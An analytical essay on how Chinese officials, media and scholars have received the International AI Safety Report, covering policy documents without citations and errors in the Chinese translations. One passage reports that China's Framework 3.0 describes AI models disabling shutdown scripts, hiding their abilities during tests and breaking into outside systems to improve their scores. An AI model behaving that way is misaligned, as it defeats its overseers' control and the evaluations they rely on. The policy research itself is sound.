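# How Chinese officials and media have received the International AI Safety Report

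## What is the International AI Safety Report, and how is China tied to it?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition. The Report summarises published research for governments on what these systems can do, what risks they pose, and which techniques reduce those risks, but it does not recommend policies.

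The British government commissioned the Report in November 2023, at a summit that China attended. China has since nominated one of the experts who comment on the drafts. A Chinese official could therefore regard the Report either as shared evidence that China helped to bring about or as a British product with a few Chinese contributors, and the founding documents give some support to both views.

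### The Bletchley summit

The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, James and Suleiman reported for Reuters. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the British government, concerns "frontier" AI, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In it, China and the other governments acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

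The Declaration also has passages on the digital divide, help for developing countries and regulation that fits national circumstances. These were closer to the Chinese delegation's themes. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session, and Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that the delegation urged more representation for developing countries in AI governance.

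The agreement to produce the Report came on the second day, but China's part in it is less clearly documented. The UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) says that the countries represented at Bletchley agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report, and lists China among them. Yet Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants in that day's ministerial meeting, and no Chinese delegate appeared in the group photograph. The Chinese science ministry announced only on the following day that Wu had attended, The Japan Times (2023) reported. The statement that China agreed to support the Report comes from the British government. A week after the meeting, a British minister told Parliament that all the countries present had welcomed "the UK's initiative", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament's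 *Thursday 9th November 2023* (2023).

The UK government has described the Report both as "the UK's initiative" and as a report that China agreed to support. The difference in wording matters for later Chinese reactions, but China seems unlikely to have had any serious objection to the project, since it had a nominee on the Report's advisory body by 1 February 2024.

### Editions and scope

In 2023, the British government set narrow terms for the report. Its writers were to summarise existing research without producing new material, and to inform policy without recommending any. Those terms have held. In February 2024, the UK Government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* announced the advisory panel and changed the title from the "State of the Science" Report to the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety.

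The interim edition followed in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, under another title, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). It credited 75 experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, with 96 contributors. It covers malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and malfunctions, including loss of control, where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. It also covers effects on society, from jobs to privacy and copyright.

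Two shorter Key Updates came later that year. The team had decided that the field was moving too quickly for a single annual report, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The first update, on capabilities and their implications for risk, appeared on 15 October 2025, and the second, on technical safeguards and risk management, on 25 November.

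The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, and no later one had appeared by early December 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright to other assessments, including the UN Scientific Panel's, which Bengio also co-chairs. As a result, the 2026 edition has no chapter on the gap in AI research and development between rich and poor countries. Both earlier editions had one, and it covered the subject closest to what the Chinese delegation raised at Bletchley.

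### An international report with a British office

The British government has made the case for calling the Report international. Its *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* described the January 2025 edition as "mandated by more than 30 countries including France, China and the United States". Bengio has also written of an "international mandate" in a post on *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. That mandate takes institutional form mainly in the Expert Advisory Panel, to which governments and international organisations nominate members. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, including China but not the United States, nominated members, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy economies).

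Panel members comment on drafts but do not approve the text. Bengio and the writers decide what goes in, and each edition has carried a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments behind it. If disagreement persists, the procedures in the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice allow dissenting views to be recorded, and the interim edition ends with a section headed "Differing views".

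British officials often compare this arrangement with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The two synthesize research in a similar way but give governments different roles. IPCC member states approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes the result hard to disown for any government that took part. Governments do not approve the text of the AI Safety Report. The writers' independence makes the report more credible as science, but it also means that neither China nor any other government is committed to its contents.

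The argument that the Report is Western-led rests on who runs it. Britain commissioned Bengio, who works in Montreal, and set up the secretariat inside its own AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff at that institute and five at Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded. The Crown holds the copyright, and each edition has a serial number from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. All three full-length volumes have forewords, written separately or jointly, by a British minister and a minister from the country hosting the next summit (South Korea, then France, then India).

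In January 2025 the UK Government promised to keep providing the secretariat only "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", and expected talks at the UN and in the network of AI safety institutes to inform the choice. China would have had a voice in the UN talks, but it was outside the network, whose ten initial members met without it in San Francisco in November 2024, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* recounts. A year after the promise, the secretariat was still in the British institute. The Report itself has moved off the government's website, and the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page now redirects readers to a separate site.

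None of this is evidence that Britain shapes the findings. The British government denies that any government or company influenced the content. It is an interested party, but the published division of labour is consistent with the denial. A reader in Beijing can stress either the report's mandate and authorship or its administration, whichever is convenient. Sometimes the choice may only reflect how someone catalogued the report. A Chinese document-sharing site lists the 2026 edition, *2026年国际人工智能安全报告* (2026), with "UK government" as its author, but lists the first Key Update, *国际人工智能安全报告* (2025), under "unknown institution".

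### The Chinese contributors

Zeng Yi (listed in the Report as Yi Zeng), a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has been China's nominee for every full-length edition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, was in the writing group for each of these editions, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were senior advisers for all of them. Leila Khalatbari and Pascale Fung, both with ties to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, contributed to the first two. The Chinese AI company Zhipu reviewed the January 2025 edition. The 2026 edition lists no mainland Chinese company among its industry reviewers and does not explain why.

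Some governments nominated officials, including Turkey, which chose one from its industry ministry, and the United States, which, while it took part, chose one from the Department of Commerce. China nominated a scientist, as Germany and India did. It may have done so partly because a scientist can argue about evidence without committing a ministry to anything. But the Chinese government has not explained its choice, and nominating a scientist is common, so the choice is weak evidence of its motives.

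### What weight a Chinese source can bear

Outside observers often collect Chinese statements on AI without distinguishing between speakers. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that campaigns on AI risk, combines statements by the government and by "prominent figures". This suits the memo's purpose of showing willingness to cooperate, but it is less useful for studying the state's position because the speakers carry very different authority.

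A speech by a top leader has the most authority of any official text. Officials at every level take their line from it, and its drafters choose the wording with care. MIRI quotes Xi Jinping calling in 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". The Report has a chapter on loss of control, but the idea circulates widely, and Xi could have taken it from many places, including Chinese ones. Only a passage that names the Report as its source shows that an official text drew on it.

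Ministry documents come next. They bind fewer people than a leader's speech but are more specific, and they vary considerably. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, distinguishes national guidance from regulations, ethics rules, voluntary standards and local measures, and covers expert views under a separate heading. A citation of the Report in a regulation would be significant, while one in an annex to a voluntary standard would mean only that the drafters had read the Report and found it useful.

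State media are harder to classify. The party or the state owns Xinhua, People's Daily and China Daily, so an article in one of them shows that its editors considered the subject acceptable, but not necessarily more than that. Much of their coverage of foreign reports is ordinary news, with a date, a summary and some quotations from the chair. China Daily, for example, picked out the passages in the 2026 edition on Chinese models and China's AI safety framework. That selection is good evidence of what the editors wanted readers to notice, but we can infer little from it about what any ministry thinks of the Report's findings. A signed commentary that adopts the Report's argument would be stronger evidence than a news item of the same length.

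Research institutes attached to ministries draft papers that sometimes turn into policy. A citation in one of these papers suggests that officials had access to the Report. Showing that the Report's material reached policy requires finding it, case by case, in documents the ministry itself issued. Access to officials doesn't guarantee influence either. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions launched in Paris in February 2025, brings together leading experts but faces obstacles in turning ambition into influence, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

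University scholars are the most common source, but the weakest evidence of the state's views. On 24 February 2026, a governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published Liu and Yuan (2026), *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*. Liu and Yuan are research assistants, though their article looks official because Fudan is a public university and the centre's name is at the top of the page. The article shows that people at Fudan read the Report within weeks of its release, but not that anyone in government saw it.

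Senior scholars present a different problem, because many of those best placed to praise the Report helped to make it. The UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list states that the Expert Advisory Panel "will share and promote the findings" in members' own countries, so when Zeng speaks well of the Report in Beijing, Zeng is doing what the panel asks of every nominee. In 2023, Yao and Zhang founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, with the Report's chair, Bengio, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Concordia AI, whose newsletters are a main English-language source on the Chinese debate, employs one of the Report's writers. These ties don't make any of them unreliable, but they do mean that their approval is not independent evidence of how China has received the Report.

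Some people also hold several positions at once. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, Zeng co-led a report on AI safety for the World Internet Conference, a forum that China's internet regulator organises. His co-leader was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. A passage in the conference report could reflect the regulator's view, Zeng's own, or a compromise among its roughly 40 contributors. Scholars' involvement in the International AI Safety Report suggests that Chinese officials tolerate it, since Beijing nominated Zeng and Chinese academics have kept working on it openly, but only a statement from someone with the authority to endorse it would show official endorsement.

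### When a search finds nothing

Much of the evidence on official attitudes is the absence of any mention of the International AI Safety Report, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a mention if one existed. If a search would miss an existing mention with probability *m*, finding nothing multiplies the odds that there is none by 1/*m*. Those odds rise tenfold if *m* is 0.1, but only by a quarter if *m* is 0.8.

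For Chinese material, *m* is often high. Institutes and scholars publish much of their commentary on WeChat, where outside search engines index little of it and authors can delete posts. Older pages on institutional websites disappear without an archived copy. Varying names also make searching harder. The Report has had four English titles since 2023, and translators can render the longer ones in several ways. Bengio's surname appears in Chinese text as 本吉奥, as 本希奥, and sometimes in Latin letters. The headline of a Tsinghua institute's May 2026 news page, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), uses Latin letters, so a search for either Chinese spelling would miss it.

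A reader is much less likely to miss a mention of the Report in a single document that anyone can read from start to finish. If a published national plan does not name the Report, a reader can confirm the omission, but the omission alone does not explain the reason for it. Concordia AI discusses an official Chinese text that left out biological and nuclear risks from AI, and warns against taking this as a sign of indifference. The drafters may have wanted to emphasize China's role in a workshop on chemical safety, and government bodies had raised the missing risks elsewhere. Drafters who never cite foreign expert reports will not cite this one either, whatever they think of it. An omission is better evidence of a ministry's view of the Report when the same ministry names comparable international assessments in the same kind of document.

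## Have Chinese government documents cited the Report?

Chinese government documents have probably not cited the Report. No citation of it by name has been found in any of China's main government texts on AI, which refer instead to UN resolutions, international standards bodies and earlier Chinese initiatives. Some of these texts were short enough to check in full. The others were checked only through extracts or specialists' summaries, which could miss a footnote.

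### From the 2023 initiative to the 2025 action plan

China issued its Global AI Governance Initiative on 20 October 2023, twelve days before the Bletchley summit opened, so the Initiative could not have cited the Report. It is still a useful baseline for how Chinese officials wrote about AI before the Report existed. The text, which China (2025) later resubmitted to a UN commission, is a set of short principles without footnotes or statistics. It asks countries to assess risks and share best practices but mentions no study of those risks. It also supports talks "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. The preference for the UN and the lack of citations therefore both predate the Report.

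Two more policy statements followed within months of the interim edition of May 2024, and neither names it. The World AI Conference, China's main annual AI gathering, issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance on 4 July, and China proposed an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan on 27 September. The plan comes closer to the Report's subject, since it proposes joint risk assessment of AI research and applications. It also backs assessment frameworks under the UN that take developing countries' interests into account.

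On 9 September 2024, between those two statements, TC260, the Chinese committee that writes national cybersecurity standards, released the first of three AI safety frameworks. According to its introduction, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. Chinese officials often justify a new text by presenting it as carrying out an earlier Chinese one.

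The most informative omission is in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, dated 26 July 2025. The plan does not mention the Report, although two editions had been published by then, including the first full edition six months earlier. Its tenth point calls for "timely risk assessment of AI" without referring to any existing assessment. The eleventh supports the "establishment and early operation" of the UN Scientific Panel, which did not yet exist.

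That is the best evidence in any of these texts that officials preferred another channel, but it has limits. The document mentions the UN Scientific Panel as an institution to set up, in a passage about carrying out the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement, where a report from outside the UN would have been out of place. Its point on technical standards also names two non-UN bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. China is a full member of both and votes on their standards, whereas its nominee to the Report's Expert Advisory Panel can only comment on drafts.

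### Framework 2.0 and the texts of November 2025

TC260 released the second version of its framework on 15 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator, guided the work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework is not binding but could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. A citation would be more natural in the framework than in a diplomatic declaration, because a technical guide has to explain why something is considered a risk.

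Published accounts describe the AI Safety Governance Framework as the product of a domestic process. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), in Science and Technology Daily, reports that the government drafted the framework with professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies. It also links the first version closely to the 2023 Initiative. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the main changes as a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), in China Daily, describes a shift from a static list of risks to managing AI over its whole life cycle. These accounts cover the framework's origins and structure but do not establish whether version 2.0 refers to the Report, so an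 omission is unconfirmed.

China had an opportunity to cite scientific evidence when the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development asked for contributions on science, technology and innovation in the age of AI. China's contribution, dated 17 November 2025, consists of four existing documents in Chinese and English: the 2023 Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration, the capacity-building plan and the 2025 Action Plan. None of them names the Report or any other assessment of AI, foreign or Chinese.

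The texts already existed and nobody appears to have revised them for the occasion, so they should not count as four further omissions. The new information is that Chinese officials chose to send statements of policy when a science commission asked them for a contribution.

Ten days later, the State Council Information Office, which publishes the central government's white papers, released one on arms control. Concordia AI's warning against reading too much into the omission of biological and nuclear risks was about this paper. Its AI passages call for human control of weapons and, on chemical risks, mention the workshop China hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Concordia AI's summary of the paper does not mention the Report. Concordia AI has one of the Report's writers on its staff, so it would probably have noted a citation, though a summary of this length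 could still leave one out.

### Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026

In his keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping made a call to "forestall loss of control". This wording was unusually close to the Report's for a top Chinese leader. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies considers it Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi had given a similar warning to the Politburo in January, but about future technologies in general.

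MIRI and the DigiChina contributors quote no passage from the speech that cites the Report, and the wording has older Chinese precedents. Xi wanted to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The 2023 Initiative, which predates the Report, contains nearly the same phrase, "ensure that AI always remains under human control". MIRI also records that in July 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, urged the Security Council to prevent AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse".

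The same words may not mean the same thing. Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati is unsure whether China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about alignment, the concern that AI systems may pursue goals their developers did not intend.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another DigiChina contributor, reads the speech as more outward-looking. Lu argues that as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing has more reason to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns. If so, mentioning an international scientific report would have served Xi's purpose. But keynote speeches seldom cite sources, so the omission is only slight evidence against Lu's reading.

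Alongside the speech, the National Development and Reform Commission issued an AI cooperation plan and the Cyberspace Administration issued an initiative on governing AI agents. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, quotes a line in the cooperation plan about "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South". The line presents China as a supplier of shared science, so it would be awkward to credit a report with a British secretariat there. None of the DigiChina contributors mentions the Report in connection with either document.

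Official warnings have since become stronger. *Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), describes a mid-November 2026 warning in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". This phrase is not evidence of the Report's influence either, because the British mathematician I. J. Good was using it in 1965.

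### Framework 3.0

TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026. The committee worked under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance with the regulator's data and technology centre, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, research institutes and companies, according to an official announcement on Xinhua's website (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The announcement again presents the series as putting the 2023 Initiative into practice.

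TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the best test of how Chinese drafters handle evidence, because it makes factual claims that must have had sources. A box near the start describes models that disabled shutdown scripts so that they could keep working, models that hid their abilities once they recognised a test, and models that broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The framework attributes all this to "relevant industry reports" (业界相关报道). A second box, on autonomous cyberattacks, credits "relevant research and tests". Neither box identifies a laboratory, a model or a publication.

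The February 2026 edition of the Report could have supplied some of this material, but probably not all of it. Anthropic and other developers did not begin disclosing break-ins of the kind described until late July 2026. The drafters must have been following more recent events, and they did not name their sources for those either.

Other passages also reuse Chinese texts. The principle on preventing loss of control ends with the 2023 Initiative's wording on keeping AI under human control, which is identical in the Chinese. A passage on supply chains repeats the Initiative's complaint about "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" and adds export controls. The principle on international cooperation names one organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China established in Shanghai.

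The Report does not appear in the framework's preface, governance principles or opening pages on risk. A named citation could still appear later, as the two language versions together run to about 130 pages, including appendices and acknowledgements. The officials and experts who explained the framework to state television did not mention a citation. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a transcript on China National Radio's website, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes China's approach as a practical reference for AI safety governance worldwide.

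### Foreign Ministry briefings and ministry websites

Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that, the day after the release, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about American technology leaders' calls to slow AI development and about China's assessment of AI risks. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun pointed to Framework 3.0 and described the UN as the main channel for global AI governance. He did not name the Report, though he might well have if the government treated it as its standard reference on AI risk. His answer suggests that the ministry does not use the Report that way, but it doesn't show that the ministry rejects the Report, since he was promoting a new domestic document.

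Guo had been sharper the day before, when responding to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who had called for a slowdown. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) covers the response. One of the three, Dario Amodei, had also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. Guo's rebuke was aimed at executives of rival companies and their talk of competition with China, and none of it applies to Bengio or the Report.

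A week earlier another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had used the opening of a training workshop for 37 countries to promote the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). These remarks did not mention the Report.

Wider searches also found nothing:

- **Foreign Ministry:** a news search for the Report's English name with "Foreign Ministry spokesperson" returned no statement naming it.
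- **Cyberspace Administration:** a web search for the Report's Chinese name, 国际人工智能安全报告, with the regulator's name and web address returned no page of its site naming the Report.
- **Science ministry:** a web search for a Chinese name of the interim edition, 先进人工智能安全国际科学报告, with the ministry's name and web address returned no ministry page. It did return British government pages, such as the one for Bengio's interim edition.

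The science ministry's result is the most surprising, since its vice minister led the delegation to Bletchley. But the search tried only one Chinese version of the title, so it may have missed citations. The Foreign Ministry search would miss remarks available only in Chinese. No search covered the industry ministry's own site.

MIRI's memo, which collects official statements up to October 2026, provides a check that does not depend on guessing the right title. None of the statements it quotes cites the Report, even though an endorsement would have strengthened the memo's argument.

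### Why the silence?

Three explanations are plausible: Chinese officials may dislike a British product, prefer the UN, or cite few outside reports in texts of this kind. Checking which other sources the same drafters name could help distinguish between these explanations.

| Text | Names the Report? | Outside bodies or evidence mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Predates it | The UN |
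| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | No | The UN |
| Capacity-building plan, September 2024 | No | UN resolution and development goals |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | No | UN agreements, the planned UN Scientific Panel, standards bodies |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Open | Open |
| Submission to UN science commission, November 2025 | No | As in the four policy statements it reproduces |
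| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | Not in Concordia AI's summary | Chemical weapons organisation's workshop |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Not in the quoted passages | None in the quoted passages |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Not in the opening pages | World AI Cooperation Organization, unnamed industry reports |

The right-hand column mostly supports the third explanation. It lists institutions, agreements and events, but no published assessments of AI. Leaving out the Report is therefore normal for these drafters and is weak evidence of what they think of it.

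The habit of not citing foreign work is limited to one type of document. It evidently does not extend to research reports, even those from bodies close to a ministry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, cites foreign work freely. The first page of its report on governing AI risks, *人工智能风险治理报告（2024年）* (2024), cites Stanford University's AI Index for a count of 123 serious incidents of AI misuse in 2023, and the International Monetary Fund for the finding that AI will affect 40% of jobs. The expert report that the World Internet Conference published in 2025 cites a threat assessment by the EU's cybersecurity agency in a footnote.

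A preference for the UN accounts well for the institutions in the Action Plan and for Guo's answer, but less well for the lack of cited evidence. The UN Scientific Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, ten weeks before Framework 3.0, so officials who wanted a UN source could have used it. The framework's opening pages do not name the panel's report, and neither did Guo in the remarks that Xinhua reported. The preference seems to concern where governments should negotiate, and it has not yet led these drafters to cite UN science.

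The explanation that Chinese officials dislike the Report because it is a British product has the least direct support. Britain's role in administering the Report is a possible motive, and Chinese officials have objected to "exclusive groups" in AI since 2023. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees the World AI Cooperation Organization as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. But the objection to exclusive groups is older than the Report, and Schaefer is describing a contest over institutions. So far, no text in the table has been found to cite a comparable foreign assessment while leaving out the Report.

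## Who translated the Report into Chinese, and what did the translation change?

The British government published a Chinese summary of the Report's interim edition and another of its January 2025 edition. There is no sign that a Chinese ministry, institute, publisher or company has translated a full edition, or that the 2026 edition has an official Chinese summary.

Translation into Chinese blurred two of the Report's basic terms. The 2024 summary translates "general-purpose AI", the Report's subject, with the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is hypothetical AI that would match humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Both summaries also translate "safety" with a word that can equally mean "security".

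### Two British summaries and no full translation

The British government's page for Bengio's interim edition offers the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. Its change log lists only the first publication on 17 May 2024 and a new link in October 2025, so the translations were probably there from the start. For the next edition, the government added summaries in the same five languages on 18 February 2025, almost three weeks after the English text and a week after the Paris summit, so there was no official Chinese text of that edition for people preparing for the summit.

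Neither Chinese summary of the Report names a translator. The summary of the interim edition is marked OFFICIAL, Britain's lowest security classification. The summary of the 2025 edition has a Crown copyright notice and gives a British government email address for questions. The British government issued both summaries, though a contractor may well have translated them.

| Edition | What exists in Chinese | Who issued it |
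|---|---|---|
| Interim edition, May 2024 | Executive summary | British government |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Executive summary, key findings and a note from Bengio | British government |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | A Chinese title on the English text | Document-sharing site |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | A Chinese title on the English text | Document-sharing site |

The last two rows list works that are easy to mistake for translations. The document-sharing site hosts the original English text of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and of Bengio's first Key Update under Chinese titles. The article by Liu and Yuan at Fudan University is a summary with commentary.

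A Chinese publisher could have translated the full Report without asking permission. Both full editions came out under Britain's Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt a text, even commercially, if they credit the source. Perhaps nobody did because many specialists read English and busy officials may want only the summary. A full translation may also have circulated on WeChat without outside searches finding it.

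Together with English, the five languages are the official languages of the UN, so the British government seems to have chosen them for diplomats and policymakers in general, rather than for China in particular. The full chapters, with their evidence and references, stayed in English, so a Chinese engineer who wanted to check a claim would have had to read the English text.

The Chinese summaries don't show that Beijing endorsed the Report, because the British government also published a Russian summary of the January 2025 edition, and Russia had nominated nobody to that edition's Expert Advisory Panel. The Chinese summary of the same edition names Zeng Yi as China's nominee, but it has no Chinese publisher and no foreword by a Chinese official. A translation published by a Chinese ministry would be much stronger evidence of endorsement, because someone in the government would have had to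 decide that Chinese readers should have it.

### Signs of hasty work

The Chinese texts contain mistakes that a careful editor would have caught. In the interim summary, the paragraph on disinformation breaks off mid-word as it begins to discuss watermarks and other technical countermeasures. In the 2025 summary, two versions of the same sentence about bias and loss of control appear one after the other. The closing paragraph has a sentence without a main verb. The organisation Responsible AI UK appears as "Responsible 人工智能UK", with only "AI" translated into Chinese.

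One translation error in the 2025 summary affects the Report's claim to authority. The interim summary describes research on general-purpose AI as 尚未形成科学定论, "not yet having reached settled scientific conclusions". The 2025 summary instead uses 尚未成为科学内容, "not yet having become scientific content". Taken literally, the Report seems to admit that much of its own field is not science.

The 2025 summary also makes the Chinese contribution harder to see. It gives Zeng Yi and Kwan Yee Ng their Chinese names, 曾毅 and 吴君仪, but leaves Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang in Latin letters. Both are well known in China as 姚期智 and 张亚勤, the names used in the Tsinghua headline quoted earlier. A Chinese reader skimming the list could miss two of the people they would be most likely to recognize, and searching the summary for their Chinese names would not find them.

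Official translations often contain mistakes. The English contents page of TC260's Framework 3.0, for example, misspells "management". So none of this shows that the British government cared little about Chinese readers.

### When "general-purpose AI" reads as AGI

通用人工智能 is the standard Chinese term for AGI. It is also a reasonable literal translation of "general-purpose AI", because 通用 can mean "general" or "all-purpose" and 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence". The Chinese translation of the interim summary uses it for the Report's subject throughout, except for two uses of 通用型人工智能 ("general-type AI") in one paragraph.

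The summary defines the term as 可以执行各种任务的人工智能, "AI that can perform various tasks". This definition would not help a reader who had confused the term with AGI, since AGI could also perform various tasks.

Three phrases from the interim summary show how the confusion could arise. The first, 目前的通用人工智能, means "present-day general-purpose AI" or "present-day AGI". It appears in a sentence about the wide agreement that today's systems lack the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk. Someone who reads the term as AGI would take the sentence to mean that AGI already exists but is too weak to escape human control. Many readers would suspect a mistake, because few people thought in May 2024 that AGI had arrived.

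The next sentence adds to the difficulty by discussing efforts to build 通用自主人工智能 ("general autonomous AI"), which some experts think could lead to loss of control if they succeed. The term for this future technology differs from the term for the present one only by the two characters 自主 ("autonomous").

The second phrase, 开发通用人工智能的领先公司, can mean either "leading companies developing general-purpose AI" or "leading companies developing AGI". It appears in a sentence about companies that expect their models to improve as they use more computing power and data. Several of these companies also say that they want to build AGI, so a reader who took the phrase to mean AGI would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

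The third, 通用人工智能的研发, can mean "research and development of" either general-purpose AI or AGI, and it has more political weight. According to the summary, most of this work takes place in a few Western countries and China. The original sentence is about unequal access to today's technology, an issue Chinese officials often raise on behalf of developing countries. If the term is read as AGI, the sentence puts China among a handful of countries working on human-level AI.

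The 2025 summary mostly fixes the problem. It uses 通用型人工智能 and adds "General-purpose AI" in English at the start of the key findings. The old term still appears in a figure caption and in a sentence about the technology's benefits. Nobody has published a reason for the change, but the added English suggests that someone noticed the ambiguity.

Chinese specialists also distinguish AGI from general-purpose AI. In *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a Fudan University report on trends in global AI governance, Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) use 通用人工智能 for AGI. When they refer to the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, they use 通用目的人工智能, which includes the word for "purpose" (目的). They also list Bengio among the academics who doubt that AGI is necessarily the next stage of AI. A reader used to these terms would wrongly conclude from the Chinese interim summary that Bengio was chairing a study of AGI systems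 that companies were already selling.

The wording probably misled few readers. The interim summary describes models that hold conversations, write short programs and make videos from a description, so an attentive reader could work out what it was about. No Chinese commentator is known to have misread the Report in this way. The wording is a bigger problem for anyone tracing the Report's influence, because a search for 通用人工智能 brings up a large literature on AGI that is unrelated to the Report.

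Chinese specialists may not have used the British summaries. Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, wrote *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* in English for *Foreign Policy*. The article borrows the Report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. The centre's Chinese translation calls the first two categories 滥用 and 失灵, while the British summaries use 恶意使用 and 故障. The translator evidently worked from Xiao's English without looking up the official Chinese terms. Yao Xu and colleagues call the 2026 edition 《2026年国际 AI 安全报告》 and put the English title in brackets.

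### One word for safety and security

The word 安全 means both safety (protection from accidents and unintended harm) and security (protection from attackers or threats to the state). Chinese readers know it from compounds such as 国家安全 (national security), 网络安全 (cybersecurity) and 食品安全 (food safety). The Report's Chinese title, 国际人工智能安全报告, could equally mean "International AI Security Report". The document-sharing site lists "UK government" as the 2026 edition's author, so a reader there might take it for a British paper on state security or cyberattacks.

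The Chinese word 安全 can mean either safety or security, and the translators had no obvious way to avoid the ambiguity. In a passage on models that anyone can download, the 2025 summary warns that developers cannot make sure every copy receives 安全更新. Software users know this as the term for a security patch, but here it could also mean a change that stops a model from giving harmful answers. Elsewhere, companies withhold information because of 安全顾虑, which could mean safety or security concerns. Bengio's note on OpenAI's o3 model refers to both safety and security, which the translator rendered as 安全和安保. The second term, 安保, is narrower and suggests guards and protective measures, so it would not have suited the Report's title.

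Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute is barely visible in Chinese, because 人工智能安全研究所 can translate both names. Yao Xu and colleagues mention that Britain and the United States renamed their institutes, but they explain the change by describing the institutes' work. They say the institutes moved from setting guardrails to writing technical standards and guarding against risks from international competition.

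Chinese official texts use 安全 to mean both safety and security. TC260's English version of Framework 3.0 translates it as "safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The opening sentence of the framework's governance principles uses the word three times, first in a Chinese diplomatic formula about "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security, then in a call to give development and 安全 equal weight, and finally in the phrase for AI safety risks. An English translator has to choose between "safety" and "security" for what a Chinese reader sees as one continuous subject.

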